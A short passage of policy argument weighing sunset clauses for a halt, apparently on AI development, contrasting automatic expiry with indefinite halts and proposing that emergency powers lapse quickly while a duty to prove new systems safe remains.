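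Sunset clauses pose a harder choice, because they protect against permanent abuse but make a halt easier to erode. Opponents of a halt that ends automatically after two years only have to prevent a vote to renew it, whereas whoever controls a halt that lasts until it is repealed may never give it up. A possible compromise is to let emergency powers expire quickly but keep the duty to prove that a new system is safe.
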